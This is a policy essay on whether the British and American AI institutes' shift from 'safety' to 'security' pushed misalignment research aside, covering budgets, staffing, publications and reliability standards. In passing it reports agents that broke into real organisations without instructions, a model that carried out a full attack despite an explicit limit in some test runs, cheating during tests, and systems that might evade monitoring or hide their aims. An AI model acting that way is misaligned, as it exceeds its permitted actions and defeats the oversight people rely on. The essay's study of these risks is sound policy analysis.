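In President Biden's 2023 order, regulation made up 20% of the material researchers coded and military uses made up under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, regulation made up 3% and military uses 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Both documents treat AI as a national security matter, but only the commission's report relies on an enemy to do so. Biden's order also named loss of control as a danger, so an official can evidently use security language without leaving out misalignment.

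This evidence covers only what officials wrote, and a commission on national security would naturally mention armies more often than an order covering the whole economy. It still suggests that the narrowing argument holds for threat-based language but not for security language in general. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based security language and think governments could handle many AI policies as ordinary regulation. Drug and aircraft makers, for example, already have to report test results without anyone declaring an emergency.

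Britain is the obvious place to check the prediction. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Most of his letter concerned weapons, hacking and crime, but in the last paragraph he wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". That November, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) claimed that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". But by then UK AISI had launched a fund for alignment research and begun publishing its tests for sabotage. The claim is true of Britain only if "security risks" include misalignment, in which case it is no longer a criticism.

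Kyle's letter does lend some support to the critics, because it presents misuse as today's problem and misbehaving models as tomorrow's.

### Putting misuse first

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, denied that much had changed. "The institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. When Kyle announced the name in Munich, he explained the priority by saying that keeping citizens safe was the main job of any government. He said the institute would help Britain deal with people who would use the technology "against us", according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*.

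A small government institute could reasonably start with misuse rather than misalignment. Governments know things about weapons that they can't share, so only they can properly test whether a model can help to build one. AI companies already have a commercial reason to study misalignment, since customers won't pay for an agent that ignores its instructions. Misuse tests are also likely to produce results that a minister can act on, such as the number of hours it takes to get past a model's safeguards.

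Other critics want the UK AI Security Institute to do less work on risk of any kind. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, regretted that the government had not created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using the technology. Bhatti considered the focus on "narrow AI risk" a poor use of the institute. A minister facing such criticism will find it easier to defend tests of bomb-making advice than research on whether future systems might disobey.

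A risk that is easier to measure is not necessarily larger, however. Suppose that misuse causes expected damage of £1,000 million a year and misalignment £3,000 million (invented numbers). Spending £10 million on misuse cuts that damage by 10%, and spending it on misalignment, which researchers understand less well, cuts that damage by only 2%:

misuse: 0.10 × £1,000 million = £100 million saved

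misalignment: 0.02 × £3,000 million = £60 million saved

The first £10 million should go to misuse. But testers do the easiest and most useful work first, so a second £10 million might cut the remaining £900 million of damage by only 4%, or £36 million. The government would do more good by spending that second £10 million on misalignment. It makes sense to start with misuse because it is easier to measure, but that does not justify spending the whole budget on it.

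Nobody can check the 2%. An official who has to justify every pound may count an unmeasurable benefit as zero and spend the second £10 million on misuse as well.

The commercial argument is also weaker than it looks. Companies want obedient products, but OpenAI's agents caused the July 2026 incident during internal testing, when they had fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. A company also has less reason than a government to spend money on preventing harm to outsiders, such as people whose servers its agents break into.

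### Treating the AI system as a possible insider

Security agencies have long experience with insiders, who already have access, as well as with outside attackers. A bank counts the tills every evening and requires two signatures for large payments without needing to know which cashier might steal, or why. The same kind of precaution suits an AI agent that might act without instructions, and UK AISI's control experiments already use it. On this view, security officials are well placed to deal with misalignment because they are used to distrusting things that seem to work.

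Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a political version of the argument. States want to remain the only bodies in their territory that can use force on a large scale. AI that empowers terrorists and AI that nobody can control both threaten this, so a government may address these threats for purely selfish reasons and still make other countries safer. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, which also lowered the risk of biological attack worldwide. Similarly, a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps the models away from criminals.

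Several governments and their advisers have used security language in this wider way. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists loss of control to a "rogue superintelligence" alongside attacks and war between great powers. In July 2025, the UK government announced UK AISI's alignment fund, then worth over £15 million, and described alignment research as a way of "providing strong national security foundations". The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems could act in ways "beyond our ability to control", according to Greenberg's report for the technology site Digit.

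*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors wrote in November 2026, said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee about evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry, and called for humans to keep control of AI. In that hearing, at least, concern about attackers did not draw attention away from concern about the systems themselves.

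Something similar may have happened in Washington. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives three reasons for the Trump administration's more cautious directives of June 2026: rogue behaviour by advanced models, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, and a dispute with Anthropic. But the new threshold for frontier models is based only on hacking ability, which government agencies already knew how to measure.

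The insider approach also has a weakness that better procedures can't fix. Access limits and monitoring reduce what a misaligned system can do, but they don't show developers why it has the wrong aim or how to build one that doesn't, and a sufficiently capable system might evade them. Alignment researchers study these questions and need transcripts and failures to be published, but security agencies are used to keeping such material secret.

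The government's handling of its voluntary testing framework is an example of that habit. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Information reported that the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents.

It is also unclear whom a government will see as the insider. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of American citizens. Klare recounts that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". The supposed threat was a developer that wanted limits on how the military used its model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Wæver's warning that governments may use security language to extend their own power, and this looks like a small example.

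### Ordinary unreliability

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute in New York, think the argument about hostile users and misaligned systems leaves out what a safety engineer would ask first, which is how often the system fails at a particular job and whether society can accept that rate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes this point about military AI, where a failure might kill the wrong people.

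Their model is the American nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed some of the first methods for deciding how safe a dangerous technology has to be. He separated the engineers' job of estimating how often people will come to harm from society's job of deciding, through its elected institutions, how much harm to accept. Society's decision involves more than adding up the harm, since people may think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

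No government has led a comparable debate about AI, so developers have set their own thresholds. Khlaaf and West object that this gives engineers the job that Starr reserved for the public. They also accuse AI companies of using the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the numbers that used to accompany them. For example, engineers often rate a protective device, such as an emergency valve, by how often it fails when needed.

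| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 4 (most reliable) | 0.001–0.01% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% |
| 1 | 1–10% |

A result from UK AISI gives a rough idea of how far AI is from these standards. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 4 of 49 runs, even though its instructions included an explicit limit. If that limit were a safety device, its 8% failure rate would put it in the lowest level. With so few runs, the true rate could be nearly 20%, which is too high for any level. By the rule of thumb used earlier, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim of level 2, and about 30,000 for level 4. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute chose the scenarios in which the model behaved worst.

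Khlaaf and West also object that governments test models in general instead of systems in use. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for a particular purpose, not vehicles in general. A high score on puzzles or general knowledge does little to show whether a model can pick out a military target. They criticise the focus on broad capabilities in testing by UK AISI and the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate such models.

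The renaming worried Khlaaf for the same reason. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she welcomed signs that the institute might examine the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would approve systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry.

Other critics of the renaming were concerned about harms to civilians. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had promised that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped bias from the institute's work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that he pointed to scandals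 over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Kyle answered that other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through a prize fund called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

American civil liberties groups have a similar complaint about NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. The new one has no equivalent, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A surveillance system that wrongly flags innocent people can be secure against hackers and do what its operators intended, so neither a misuse test nor an alignment test would necessarily catch this.

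This is the only one of the four answers in which misalignment is part of the distraction. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West called claims about models' autonomy speculative and said that talk of existential risk had helped companies sell AI to the military. The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into real organisations without being told to, have made "speculative" hard to defend.

Their criticism of UK AISI is also partly misplaced. The institute tests general models to find out what dangerous things someone could do with them, which is a different task from certifying a targeting system. The criticism would be fair if an army treated the institute's results as certification.

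Safety engineers and alignment researchers have more in common than their dispute suggests. Khlaaf and West define safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, even when the harm results from what the system was meant to do. An agent that attacks a stranger's server is unsafe by this definition, whatever its "aims" are. Both groups want to know what a system does in real use when nobody is attacking it, a question that a security agency can easily leave until last.

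### Money, staff and publications

Any shift in attention should be visible in budgets. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. DSIT (2025), the department that runs UK AISI, planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. These figures fit the comparison, since an eighth of £60 million is £7.5 million, or $10 million at about $1.33 to the pound.

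In October 2026 the British government added £120 million to the institute's budget. If the money is spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27, the budget will rise by half, to £90 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced much larger sums for defence against biological and cyber attacks. The table lists these alongside earlier British programmes.

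| Programme | Main concern | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | Biological threats | £165 million |
| National Cyber Shield and a new vulnerability centre | Cyber attacks | £130 million |
| Extra money for UK AISI | All the institute's subjects | £120 million |
| Alignment Project | Misalignment | £27 million, including partners' money |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Attacks on AI systems | £8.22 million at the start |
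| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Misuse and failures of critical systems | £5 million |

The two largest programmes total £295 million, about 11 times as much as the Alignment Project. That ratio exaggerates the neglect of misalignment, partly because laboratories and disease surveillance cost far more than grants to mathematicians and would also be useful against a natural epidemic. The institute also spends some of its own budget on alignment and control, though it doesn't publish how much. The Challenge Fund is hard to classify, since Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes grants of up to £200,000 for both preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

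The figures also leave open whether "attention" means a share of the budget or the amount spent. Suppose that misalignment gets 30% (an invented share) of a £60 million budget, or £18 million. If ministers then raise the budget to £90 million because they are worried about hackers, and misalignment's share falls to 25%, it gets £22.5 million. A critic could correctly say that misalignment had become a lower priority, even though the institute was spending more on it than ever.

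Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This bears on independence because, although the laboratory is separate from UK AISI, the government will now depend on gifts from companies whose models the institute tests.

The British and American institutes differ as much in staffing as in funding. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an advisory board that includes both people from national security and machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The American centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, ABC News reports.

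The White House has also drawn the centre closer. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Reuters, the three senior officials whose move to the White House emerged in October were to report to Michael Kratsios, who runs science policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the centre will soften or withhold findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Neither side can yet point to a changed finding or a larger budget. But with the cyber director as one of its two supervisors, the centre will probably find it easier to get approval for a hacking test than for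 a study of deception.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In June Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, had relayed a narrower claim, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The centre's own list of releases at NIST contradicts the broad version. After Hsiao's article came out, the centre published at least five things:

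- an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2
- the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, also Chinese
- an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3
- the October guidance on incidents
- the November draft on measuring uplift

The last of these five documents appeared after the Associated Press story, and the other four appeared before it. The narrower claim fits the list well, since none of the five assesses a leading American model, although the Kimi K3 assessment used some for comparison. Three assess foreign models, one is about misuse, and one is about what agents do without instructions. Five documents are too few to reveal a policy. But the most capable models are American, so a ban on publishing assessments of them would hide the cases in which misalignment could do the most damage.

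### Britain and the United States as a natural experiment

The two institutes may look like a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups that events have treated differently. Both began in late 2023 with "safety" in their names, and both dropped the word in 2025, within four months of each other. Their work on misalignment has since been very different. UK AISI publishes tests for sabotage and funds 60 alignment projects, while the American centre has published a study of cheating and contributed to guidance on incidents.

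Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but Britain kept up its alignment work, so losing the word does not by itself explain the neglect of misalignment. Britain's new name uses "security", while the American one uses "standards and innovation". NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium that began with about 200 industry partners, and said the group would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, The National reported. In the United States, a wish to help industry and beat China may have done more than a security framing to push misalignment aside.

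Too much else differs for the comparison to prove this.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £60–66 million before the 2026 increase | $10 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Parent body | A science and technology department | A measurement and standards agency |
| Politics in 2025 | Same party in power before and after the renaming | New president, who had revoked the previous AI order |
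| Domestic AI industry | Smaller | Most of the leading developers |
| Role with industry | Research and testing | Main point of contact for companies, as well as testing |

Any of these alone could explain the difference. With $10 million, the American centre might have had to drop misalignment even under an enthusiastic president. American officials also have more to lose by embarrassing their own country's companies. Having Irving as chief scientist could also matter, since he had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and wanted governments to work on alignment.

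The new names probably reflected the institutes' choices more than they caused them, since each institute mostly carried on in the direction it had already taken. UK AISI announced its work on safety cases for loss of control in August 2024, six months before it became a security institute. The American institute published its guidance on misuse, which excludes accidents, in January 2025, while Biden was still president and the institute still had "safety" in its name. The TRAINS taskforce, with its list of weapons and cyber risks, is older than that guidance.

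Britain's record shows that an institute can have a security name and close ties to the intelligence agencies without giving up research on misalignment, but we can't tell from it how much more the institute would have done under its old name.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on whether tests built to measure misuse also tell anyone about misalignment. They do as long as models fail them, because the chance that a model has both the ability and the tendency to cause a catastrophe can't be higher than the chance that it has the ability:

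P(ability and tendency) ≤ P(ability)

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the argument that they probably lacked the skills to cause a catastrophe. The risk can be no higher than the chance that a model has those skills, so the argument is strong when that chance is 1% and weak when it is 90%. Until recently, people who want to put misuse first could therefore claim that their tests covered misalignment too, but that claim gets weaker as models pass more of the tests.

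Misuse tests have also informed the study of misalignment by accident. The Hugging Face break-in, Mythos 5's action against a real person and the cheating that the American centre studied all happened during tests of ability. An agency concerned only with hostile users would have run the same tests and collected the same evidence, but it would have learned about misalignment only if somebody had read the transcripts as well as the scores. Reading them costs little compared with building the test, so to that extent the two subjects don't have to compete for money.

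This kind of evidence has gaps, though. Agents in a hacking test are told to attack something, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how an agent would act when doing accounts. A model that hid its aims well would also leave nothing obvious in a transcript. Studying these cases takes experiments that only a programme on misalignment would fund.

The other large disagreement is about timing. If criminals gain dangerous skills within months, while misaligned systems remain harmless for many years, an agency can safely deal with criminals first. In February 2025 Kyle could still describe misbehaving models as a problem for the future. The July 2026 incidents came 17 months later, and five months after UK AISI announced its first alignment grants. An agency that had waited for a demonstration would have started choosing its first projects only after the attack.
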